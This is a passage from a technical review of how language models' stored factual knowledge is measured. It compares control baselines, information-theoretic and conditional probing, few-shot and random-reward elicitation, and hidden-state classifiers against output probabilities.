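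The control is more useful for comparing models under the same method. On the reduced test set, BERT-large scored 52.7% with OptiPrompt and BERT-base scored 50.8%, while their controls scored 19.3% and 19.9%. The larger network was no better at learning from the examples, so Zhong and colleagues suggest that it stores one or two percent more of the facts. For ALBERT, a related model, retraining all the parameters on the examples instead of tuning a prompt raised the score from 44.6% to 52.8%. But it also raised the control from 16.9% to 21.1%, so about half of the gain may have come from the examples.

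### Why neither correction gives a strict bound

Let $C$ be the control's score. By the earlier formula for the probe score, the corrected score $S - C$ is at most $k$ only if

$$(1-k)f \le km + C$$

The control's score plus the misses must be at least as large as the false positives. This isn't guaranteed, because a random network is harder to teach than trained BERT and never makes the guesses that BERT learned from its training text.

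The corrected score can also be far too low. The control scores 60.1% on the native-language relation by answering "French", so subtraction would reduce the score of a model that knew every fact in that relation and answered perfectly from 100% to 39.9%.

The hard-fact count has the same two weaknesses. BERT may well know many of the easy facts, such as that an edible mushroom is a kind of mushroom. Handwritten prompts get 41.5% of the easy facts right without any help from the examples. The average of 21.4% counts all easy facts as unknown. Assuming that BERT knows easy facts at the same rate as hard ones raises the estimate to 33.0%, and even this may be low, because easy facts tend to have common objects that appeared often in BERT's training data.

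In the other direction, Zhong and colleagues warn that hard facts may still be predictable from the examples. Two of their hard facts are that Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo and William Lyon Mackenzie King in Ottawa. LPAQA's prompt produced "London" for both, AutoPrompt's produced "Copenhagen" and "Montreal", and OptiPrompt's produced the correct cities. BERT may have stored where these men worked, or the prompt could have taught it to name the capital of whichever country a person seems to come from. The three fitted models could not learn that rule from the examples because they have no stored information about capitals. The hard-fact count therefore excludes what the examples can teach a model that starts with no knowledge, but it may include facts that BERT predicts by combining the examples with other information it has stored.

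### A lower bound that does hold

Researchers who study grammar in language models had a similar dispute, and one side proved a lower bound. These researchers train probing classifiers to predict, for instance, a word's part of speech from the model's internal vectors. Many preferred simple classifiers because they feared a complex one would learn the task on its own. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should always use the most accurate classifier they can find.

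Their argument treats probing as an estimate of mutual information. Let $T$ be the label and $R$ the model's representation, meaning the vectors it computes. The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to state a label, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the number still needed by someone who can see $R$ and make perfect use of it. The mutual information is the saving:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

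Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, since that would require the true probability of each label given each vector. A probe supplies its own probabilities $q$, and the average number of bits needed when using these is the cross-entropy:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \text{average KL divergence of } q \text{ from the truth}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, so an imperfect probe can only raise the cross-entropy. It follows that

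$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For English parts of speech, $H(T)$ was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT's vectors brought this down to 0.23, so the vectors carry at least about 3.38 bits. (Researchers estimate both terms from samples, so a measured value can stray a little from the true bound.)

Early work on factual probes drew the same conclusion, but here it doesn't depend on an assumption about guessing. When a probe gives high probability to wrong labels, its cross-entropy rises and the bound falls. If we apply the measure to facts, with the object as $T$, a probe also gains nothing from favoring the majority answer. Suppose 60% of the people in a relation speak French and 40% speak English. A prompt that makes the model give French a probability of 0.6 and English 0.4 for every subject scores 60% on top-1 accuracy. But its cross-entropy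 is 0.971 bits, which equals the entropy of the answers, so the bound is zero.

The bound applies to mutual information, which does not measure knowledge of facts. If each subject in the answer key has one object, the subject's name determines the object, so the mutual information between them is already as high as it can be before any language model reads the name. Similarly, Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's vectors carry exactly as much information about the label as the original sentence does, as long as no two inputs produce the same vectors. The same reasoning applies to a network with random parameters that keeps its inputs distinct, so trained BERT, random BERT and a printed list of names would all have the same mutual information with the birthplaces.

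They differ in where the link between Dante and Florence comes from. With enough training facts, a powerful probe would learn the link itself, and the bound would rise towards its maximum even for the printed list. Pimentel and colleagues accept this for grammar and hold that, in terms of information, learning a task is the same as finding it encoded in the vectors. A factual probe, however, is supposed to distinguish the two. Pimentel and colleagues also concede that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the model, and they urge researchers to define how easily a probe can extract the information.

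Their experiments also help explain why a probe score is no longer a lower bound once a control score is subtracted from it. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In principle, one can recover the word, and therefore its fastText vector, from BERT's vector, so BERT must carry at least as much information as fastText. Yet in six of the 11 languages tested, BERT's estimated advantage for parts of speech was zero or below, falling to −0.13 bits for Turkish. Each estimate is a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low, and the same is true of a probe score minus a control score.

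### What a model adds to a baseline

An encrypted document carries the same information about its topic as the original, but only the original is useful to a reader without the key. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this example to argue for measuring usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the family, for instance all linear classifiers, the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member can reach:

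$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right]$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label $Y$ after reading $R$. Under this definition, a trained network can create usable information by computing something that a simple predictor could not. Trained and random BERT can therefore contain different amounts of usable information.

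Hewitt and colleagues then ask what a representation adds to a baseline $B$, such as a fixed vector for each word. The usual method trains one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, then subtracts the baseline probe's score from the other. They show that this can mislead. Suppose a representation encodes a word's part of speech only where the word is used in an unusual way. Since most uses are ordinary, its probe would score lower than the baseline's and the difference would be negative, even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

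Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes:

$$\text{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

$\phi(X)$ is the representation, which zeros replace in the second probe. Conditional probing therefore doesn't penalize a representation for lacking information that the baseline already supplies. In ELMo, the first of the two upper layers led the second by 0.04 bits on parts of speech under plain subtraction (0.20 against 0.16), and by 0.02 bits under conditional probing (0.22 against 0.20). In RoBERTa, conditional probing showed that only the part-of-speech information already present in the input layer fades in the later layers, while the information that depends on context survives much deeper. Subtraction had suggested that part-of-speech information as a whole fades in those layers. For names and sentiment, conditional probing didn't change the results.

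Similarly, in the religion example, subtracting the control's score penalized BERT for eight facts that the control got right and BERT got wrong. A conditional version would compare a predictor trained on the control's output alone with one trained on the outputs of both the control and BERT, so those eight facts would no longer count against BERT. The hard-fact count is a rough version of this, since it counts the facts that BERT gets right and the baselines can't.

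A conditional measure still does not count a stored fact that the baseline can also predict. The fact that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala may have appeared many times in BERT's training text, but a baseline that uses the names can also predict it, so it adds nothing to the score. The result measures how much stored facts add to the available clues, which can be much less than the model has stored. Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on grammar, names and sentiment, so we can only infer how it behaves on facts.

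### Measuring how much the tuning absorbed

Instead of correcting the score, a researcher could measure how much information the tuning took from the examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for this. Before the model trains on each example, record its loss on that example, which is the number of bits it would need to encode the correct answer. Add these up over one pass through the data, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

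$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

In this formula, $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the parameters just before example $i$, $\theta^*$ for the final parameters, $\ell$ for the loss on one example and $L_{\text{test}}$ for the average loss on new examples. If the labels are random, the model learns nothing that helps on new examples, so the total is close to zero.

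An invented example shows how the measure could separate elicitation from teaching. Two models each start with a loss of 6 bits per fact and end at 2 bits after 1,000 examples. The first model's loss drops to 2 bits after 20 examples, so it absorbs 20 × 4 = 80 bits. The second improves steadily to the end and absorbs about 2,000 bits. The two models could match in accuracy both before and after tuning, but the first probably held most of the facts already and only needed to learn what the question was.

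The measure could be applied to OptiPrompt, since it requires only the training losses and a test set. But Donoway and colleagues develop it through proofs and toy models, and a small total of bits would not rule out that training taught the model something. Learning from a handful of examples that the answer is usually French also takes few bits. Donoway and colleagues also note that learning the answer format produces a burst of improvement early in training, which could look like elicited knowledge.

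### Fifty examples in place of a prompt

Another way to limit teaching is to leave the researcher less to optimize. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, drop the template altogether. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Pick 50 facts at random from a training set for the relation.
2. Write each one as a subject followed by its object, with only spaces between them, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901".
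3. Add the subject of the test fact, such as "Einstein".
4. Compute the probability that the model continues with each of 100 candidate objects. For an object of several tokens, multiply the probabilities of its tokens.
5. Count the fact as known if the correct object has the highest probability.

The model has to work out from the pairs that the question is about birth years. Nobody searches for a wording, so nobody can select one that happens to favour common answers. In an example of that risk from Wu and colleagues, the prompt "X is elected ____" beat "X has the position of ____" for the relation "position held", but "elected" rules out professors and favours presidents. Their input is also the same for every model, which makes models easier to compare.

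They tested four models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-7B, on 12 relations, and compared the estimator with three handwritten and three mined prompts per relation.

| Input | Correct object appears in the model's reply | Correct object chosen from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 examples, no prompt | 61% | 78% |
| Handwritten prompts | 45% | 71% |
| Mined prompts | 32% | 50% |

The lead over handwritten prompts shrinks from 16 points to 7 when the model only has to rank the options, so more than half of it probably came from the answer format. The remaining 7 points also depend on weak comparison prompts. Wu and colleagues drew these prompts at random, and some do not express the relation at all. One mined prompt for "capital" reads "X rock band from ____", and a handwritten one for "native language" reads "X means ____".

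Wu and colleagues also tested what the model takes from the examples. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 200 Nobel laureates with their birth years, and towards the end of the list the model gave the correct year an average probability of about 0.85. When they replaced 40 of the laureates with invented people, the model gave the invented birth years probabilities close to zero, and its performance on the real laureates nearby hardly changed. When they instead gave 40 real laureates wrong years, its performance on neighbouring laureates fell sharply. The model apparently treats the list as a set of true statements and recalls facts to continue it. The near-zero probabilities for invented people also suggest that the false-positive rate is very low for exact birth years, which are hard to guess from a name.

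Other relations are easier to guess, and the examples can still reveal the most common answer. If 60% of the people in a relation speak French, French will be the answer in about 30 of the 50 examples. Wu and colleagues compare their scores with random choice among 100 options, which gives 1%, but always choosing the most common object could score far higher. One of their largest reported improvements is on players' positions, where accuracy rose from 17% with handwritten prompts to 43%. On LAMA, answering "midfielder" every time scores 42%. If their test facts have a similar mix of positions, always giving the most common answer could explain the entire score.

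The model can also learn from the examples how to read answers from names, and the answer options may contain clues. Averaged over the models tested, accuracy was 99.2% on publication dates and 97.6% on the dates of events, but 66.9% on dates of birth. These averages include a model with 70 million parameters, which is very unlikely to have memorised nearly every publication date in the test. A year in the subject's name, or a correct option in a different format from the others, would produce such scores without any stored fact.

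A random-weights control would not detect this teaching, because a network must learn from text before it can use examples in its input. A better check would fit the naive Bayes program to the same 50 pairs and have it choose from the same 100 options.

The estimator can also miss facts that a model knows. Wu and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions nearly always score lower than their base models. In one case, Mistral-7B's score fell from 79.3% to 63.9%. They conclude that such training reduces latent knowledge, but the training may only make a model worse at continuing a bare list of names and years. The estimator would then miss more facts even though the model still stores them.

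### Training on coin flips

All the methods so far show the model or the probe some correct answers. Training might be able to bring out what a model already knows without showing it any. Whether it does depends on the information the training supplies, not on the type of training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on worked examples can transmit new behaviour, and that training on rewards may only amplify what the model can already do, or may go beyond it.

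Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, remove correct answers from the training signal completely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, a checker gives each one a reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the better responses more likely. Mao and colleagues replace the checker with a coin flip for each response. They prove that such rewards contain no information about correctness:

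$$I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$$

$R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ is whether the response was correct, $H_t$ is the training history so far and $X_t$ is the question.

They also prove a stronger result, that two runs with the same starting model, questions and random draws produce the same finished model even if their answer keys differ. At the first step the models are identical, so they write the same responses. The coin flips are also the same, so the responses get the same rewards and the program makes the same changes to the parameters. The models therefore remain identical at every later step, so the rewards cannot have taught them the answers.

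Mao and colleagues state the limits of this proof. The questions still carry information. Choosing the best of $N$ finished runs by accuracy also reintroduces up to $\log_2 N$ bits of information from the answer key. With eight runs this is at most three bits, but even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one. Averaging over all runs avoids this problem. The proof also does not cover labelled results that researchers used earlier to choose their settings, and Mao and colleagues chose theirs after an exploratory series of 1,224 runs.

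The main experiments used saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training, and arithmetic word problems generated from templates. At the end of the first training stage, the model solved 2.5% of the test problems. Rewards for correct answers raised this by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. Early in the next stage, which uses selected text including similar arithmetic problems, the model solved 13.5% of the problems beforehand, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs from that point finished between 59.0% and 77.5%.

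That average gain of 26.8 points was the largest among the 12 versions tested from the second stage. Only three versions gained more than 10 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8. A small gain under random rewards is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. An instruction that contains no problem cannot reveal an answer, so the model must have drawn on abilities from its earlier training. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned only a more reliable way of writing out its answers.

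None of these experiments tested stored facts. In the arithmetic problems, the model has to compute the answer from the question. Mao and colleagues also used Python programming tasks and questions about where invented people live, but the prompts for those questions stated the facts, so the model only had to find and combine them. It is unknown whether random rewards would help a model recall a fact that can't be worked out from the question, such as a person's birthplace.

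The proof does not depend on the task, so random rewards could not teach a model which object belongs to which subject. However, a model usually starts with a preference for common answers, and random updates could strengthen that preference until it answers "French" for everyone's native language. Its score would then rise through lucky guesses, even though the training never used the answer key. A trial on facts would therefore have to include relations such as "capital", where no single answer is common.

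## Classifiers trained on a model's internal states

A probe that counts a model's answers misses any fact that the model stores but rarely or never produces. Some researchers therefore train a classifier on the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for every token as the model processes text, to predict whether an answer is correct. If the classifier identifies more correct answers than the model gives, the model seems to know more than its answers show. But the classifier, like a soft prompt, learns from labelled facts, so it may also pick up information that the model does not hold.

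### Scoring answers from outside and from inside

*Inside-Out* measures knowledge by $K$, the share of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in which the correct one scores higher. Gekhman and colleagues used it to compare different ways of scoring answers. External methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, and they tested three:

- the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities;
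- the same probability adjusted for length, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage;
- P(True), the probability that the model marks an answer as correct when it reads the question and the proposed answer together.

Gekhman and colleagues use a linear classifier as their internal method. It takes the hidden state that the model computes for a question and an answer, multiplies each number in that state by a trained weight, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. They say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method yields a higher average $K$ than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

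"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The answers to each question included the model's default answer, 1,000 sampled ones, and the answer from Wikidata, which had to be added for 64% of the questions because the model had not produced it. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, then judged which answers were correct. Requiring an exact match with Wikidata's spelling would have found only 20–40% of the correct answers.

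The classifier beat all three external methods for every model and every relation. Its average $K$ was higher than the best external score by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, and the average gap was 40%. These percentages are relative, so the gap between an external score of 0.50 and a classifier score of 0.70 would be 40%. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, which used 200 sampled answers per question, the gap was 12.5%.

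P(True) was the best external method throughout, and it is the reason Llama's gap is small. The two methods based on generating the answer did much worse for that model. Llama can therefore confirm many answers it is unlikely to produce, and anyone with access to its output probabilities can detect this without a classifier.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Most surprisingly, for 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the Wikidata answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated it once. The share falls to 7.2% if it includes only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the model gave the Wikidata answer a probability below 1%.

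Chance cannot explain these cases. The judge's totals average more than 200 different answers per question about spouses, so a random ranking would put the right one first less than 0.5% of the time.

The classifier was still poor at picking the single best answer. The model's default answer was correct for 21.2% of the questions, and choosing the sampled answer that the classifier scored highest raised this to 23.7%. The sample contained at least one correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, so when a correct answer was available, the classifier chose a wrong one almost half of the time. Adding the missing Wikidata answers to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%.

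### Six answers about one bus

Gekhman and colleagues give the scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Correct | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Classifier |
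|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

In the column of plain probabilities, "Volvo" scores higher than three of the four wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so $K$ is 3/8. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count, while "Volvo" scores higher than two. The classifier ranks all eight pairs correctly. Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, and only the classifier ranked this correct answer first.

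The classifier's highest score is 0.465, so it would reject all six answers at the usual cut-off of 0.5. A perfect $K$ means only that the correct answers score higher than the wrong ones for this question.

The example is weaker evidence of a stored fact than it looks, because both correct answers share a word with the question and none of the wrong ones do. A rule that ranks answers higher when they share a word with the question would also score 8/8, though it uses no information about buses. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contain the full answer, but "Volvo B58" does not contain "Volvo Buses". Product names often include the maker's name, as Poerner and colleagues found in LAMA, so a classifier trained on facts about manufacturers could easily learn this rule.

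### What the classifier could learn from its own training

Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that a trained classifier may rely on knowledge from its own training, and they took several precautions.

The researchers chose relations that are hard to guess. They excluded occupations and players' positions, for example, because a few answers are very common. They also excluded birthplaces, because a city, a region and a country could all be correct.

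They also separated the training facts from the test facts so that, according to the main text, no subject or object appears in both. The appendix describes two filters. One removes training questions that are also in the test, and the other prevents a training subject from appearing as a test object, or the reverse, in relations such as marriage. Neither filter by itself would stop the same record label from being the correct answer to both a training question and a test question. If such overlaps remained, the classifier could learn which labels are common. This could not explain the whole gap, because the classifier also scored higher on spouses, where hardly any two people share an answer.

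The third precaution was to train mostly on questions that the model answers correctly. The training data paired the model's correct default answer with one wrong answer for each of 2,000 questions. Gekhman and colleagues chose these questions because a model's hidden states are unlikely to distinguish right from wrong answers about a fact the model does not know. The choice also limits how many new facts the classifier can learn from its labels, since the labels mostly confirm facts that the model can already produce.

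However, it introduces another difference between the correct and wrong examples. The correct ones are the model's default answers and match Wikidata's spelling. The researchers obtained the wrong ones by sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common and can produce odd answers. The classifier might therefore learn to score well-formed names higher. This would raise the ranking of the Wikidata answers that the researchers added to the test, which are all well formed. It would not be enough to single out the right author among dozens of well-formed names, but it could help.

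Separating the facts also does not prevent the classifier from learning general rules. Suppose a model stores that a singer is from Nashville and that a certain label releases country music, but not that the singer recorded for that label. A classifier could learn from other examples that artists and labels tend to match in style, and then rank the right label first. The model would have supplied both pieces of information, but not the fact being tested. The hard facts used by Zhong and colleagues had the same weakness.

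Gekhman and colleagues say they also verified by experiment that the facts in the training set do not help to classify the test answers. This addresses the transfer of particular facts, but it may not rule out the transfer of general rules, depending on the experiment's design. A random-weights control for the classifier would also be useful.

A larger classifier is more likely to learn the task itself. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, trained a two-layer network on the hidden states of all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Each input has 100,352 numbers, so the network's first layer has about 51 million weights. On algebra problems with five answer options, the network reached 52%, compared with 45% for the model's own answers. Brown and Russell argue that the correct answer must be recoverable from the hidden states, since the network isn't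 given the question. But hidden states also carry information about the question, so the network may have learned to do part of the algebra. Brown and Russell accept that powerful classifiers can learn a task, and set the concern aside because they want good labels for training a smaller model. As a measure of what Qwen knows, though, the 52% could be an overestimate.

### A trained method against untrained ones

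The comparison in *Inside-Out* may favour the classifier even if it learned nothing about the test facts. Gekhman and colleagues trained its weights on 2,000 labelled questions and used about 200 more to choose the best layer, while the external methods had no such training. In the appendix, they say that they did not specifically optimize the instructions for generating answers, and that a carefully written one might work significantly better. They also say that once the models consistently gave answers of the right type, further changes in wording made no meaningful difference.

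"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" describes its results as a lower bound, because a better internal method might find still more knowledge. That holds for the internal score, provided the classifier did not learn the facts from its own training. It may not hold for the 40% gap between the internal and external scores, because the external score, the best of three untrained methods, may also be too low. The paper's definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal method to beat every possible external method, and a better external method could shrink or eliminate the gap.

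A fairer comparison would train two classifiers the same way, one on the three external scores alone and the other on those scores plus the hidden state, as in conditional probing.

Other work suggests that output probabilities contain much that a single answer leaves out. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that when a model answers a factual question wrongly or says it is unsure, the correct answer is often among its high-probability candidates. They propose a score that counts such candidates. It would credit answers that a model nearly gave, but also likely guesses. It would miss "Volvo Buses", to which Gemma assigned almost zero probability.

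### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied how much a classifier adds beyond the output probabilities. They asked models whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not".

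Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "YES" to all 1,200 items, which came from 30 logical structures. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, so its answers gave no information about what it could distinguish. Villuri and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden states and always tested it on a structure left out of training.

The classifier's AUC was 0.964. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC resembles $K$, except that $K$ compares only answers to the same question.

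But much of this information was also in the output. Just before answering, the model gives "YES" and "NO" a score each, and Villuri and colleagues call the difference between them the margin:

$$m = \text{score}(\text{YES}) - \text{score}(\text{NO})$$

The model answers "YES" whenever the margin $m$ is above zero. For Qwen3-0.6B, every margin was above zero, but the margins were usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Ranking the conclusions by margin gave an AUC of 0.887 without any training. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the threshold for answering "NO" was far below the range of the model's scores.

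Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Villuri and colleagues chose the threshold using 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one. Showing the model four solved examples raised accuracy to about 82% and brought the average margin to almost exactly zero. The AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mainly corrected a bias toward "YES" and taught the model little about which conclusions are valid.

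| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to "YES" or "NO" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the classifier | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Classifier's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The classifier's advantage almost disappears in the larger models. The 8B model's free answers are worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Comparing the classifier only with these replies would show a large gap, but most of it comes from the answer format. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports a related finding for factual statements. Classifiers often beat a model's outputs because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they gave more correct answers with high confidence.

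The margin sometimes falls well short of the classifier. In a second task, an ant moves along a grid, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is correct. On short paths, the smallest model's margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the classifier had 0.704, a larger gap than on the logic task. On longer paths, both were close to chance, at 0.538 and 0.581. Because the linear classifier could not learn to follow the longer paths from about 1,600 training examples, it is less likely to have solved the short ones without relying on the model's computation.

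A misplaced threshold cannot have caused the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same number to every answer's score leaves $K$ unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues also compared the classifier with P(True), which is close to the margin because it uses the model's own verdict on a proposed answer. They had already made roughly the comparison that Villuri and colleagues ask for, and the classifier still did better.

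The tasks also differ. The prompts for the logic and maze problems contain everything needed to work out the answer, so the model does not have to recall a fact. The small advantage of 0.008 may therefore not carry over to questions about spouses or record labels. The results of Villuri and colleagues challenge the practice of comparing a classifier with a model's written answers more than they challenge the 40% figure.

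One of their findings does bear on P(True). They varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and the labels for the two answers. With "YES" and "NO" or similar words, the margin's ranking was fairly stable. When "B" meant a valid conclusion and "A" an invalid one, the 4B model's AUC fell to 0.03 in one arrangement, so it ranked almost everything the wrong way round. Gekhman and colleagues also used letters for P(True), with "A" for a correct answer. That order is more natural, and their P(True) scores were good, but other labels might have improved the scores and narrowed the gap.

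### Clues in the answer itself

Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write their own conclusions and trained classifiers to predict which ones were correct. They compared these classifiers with a baseline that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete. When they graded the conclusions by simple keyword matching, the baseline scored an AUC of 0.870 and the classifier 0.856. When two stronger language models graded the 4B model's conclusions, the baseline scored 0.947 or 0.970, depending on how strict the grading was, and the classifier 0.818 or 0.837.

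The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could spot many errors without knowing any logic. The short names in *Inside-Out* have fewer such clues, though the high-temperature answers in its training set may have some. Applying the same ten features to those names would show how much these clues matter.

Even the wording of a complete answer can indicate that it is probably wrong. In the yes-or-no logic task, a classifier on Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states had an AUC of 0.962 when the model saw the premises and conclusion, and 0.817 when it saw only the conclusion. The score without the premises comes mostly from clues such as negation, which was more common in the invalid conclusions. When the valid and invalid conclusions used the same words in different roles, the classifier scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so it also detected something that depended on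 the logic.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division in models' hidden states more generally. Some of the information about truth depends on the link between question and answer, and some comes from the answer alone. For a factual probe, only the first kind is good evidence that the model knows the fact. A model can rank "BMW engines" low without knowing anything about buses, because it is an odd name for a company whatever the question is.

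Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true. If so, a wrong answer that comes from a strong association would produce hidden states much like those of a correct one. "BMW" is such an answer for B58, yet the classifier in *Inside-Out* ranked it below both Volvo answers. This one example doesn't show how often the classifier succeeds on such answers.

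Classifiers can also be tested on facts the model cannot have stored, such as events after its training. Ye and colleagues found that classifiers scored 84% on rare facts from the training text, compared with 54% for the model's answers, but also scored 51–64% on events after training.

### Using another model's hidden states

If a classifier works equally well on the hidden states of a different model, it may be measuring something about the questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained classifiers to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly, some from that model's own hidden state for the question and others from another model's.

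On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no general advantage over another model's in predicting its success. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, with matching outcomes on about 80% of the factual ones. A classifier that used Gemma's hidden states could therefore predict Llama's success by estimating how hard a question was, or whether Gemma knew the answer.

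Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that each model retrieves facts from its own memory as it processes a question.

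This supports the view that hidden states contain information about what a particular model can recall, but it also shows how little of a classifier's success may depend on that information. The experiment does not directly test *Inside-Out*, because ranking answers to the same question, as that paper does, removes differences in difficulty between questions, which were the main problem in this experiment. Also, if Llama's hidden states helped to rank Gemma's answers, that might simply be because Llama knows the fact too.

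### Multiple-choice questions

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. They trained the classifier on labelled questions from each benchmark and tested it on new ones. The table gives the model's accuracy and how many points the classifier added.

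| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Classifier | Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| MMLU social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
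| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 |

Park and colleagues conclude that models often encode correct answers that they fail to choose. On most of the knowledge benchmarks, however, the classifier barely improved on the model's own choices. When a model only has to choose among printed options, its choice seems to reflect nearly all the factual knowledge that a linear classifier can find. This is consistent with *Inside-Out*, which used more obscure facts and far more candidate answers, but it suggests that a large gap between what a classifier finds and what the model answers is not typical of factual questions.

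The large gains are on benchmarks where the labels may teach the classifier a general rule. In BBQ, about half of the questions do not contain enough information to answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option for only 13–27% of the questions, while the classifier chose it for 38–51%. The classifier can learn from the training labels how often "undetermined" is correct, much as example facts can reveal a majority answer. But always choosing "undetermined" would score only about 50%, and the classifier reached 89.1% on BBQ-Age, so it must also have used the hidden states to tell many of the questions apart.

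On TruthfulQA, the classifier could similarly learn that the popular answer is usually wrong. A model trained on both the misconception and the correction may encode the right answer but still give the common one. The classifier would then learn from the labels which of the two is scored as correct, so training it is partly elicitation and partly teaching.

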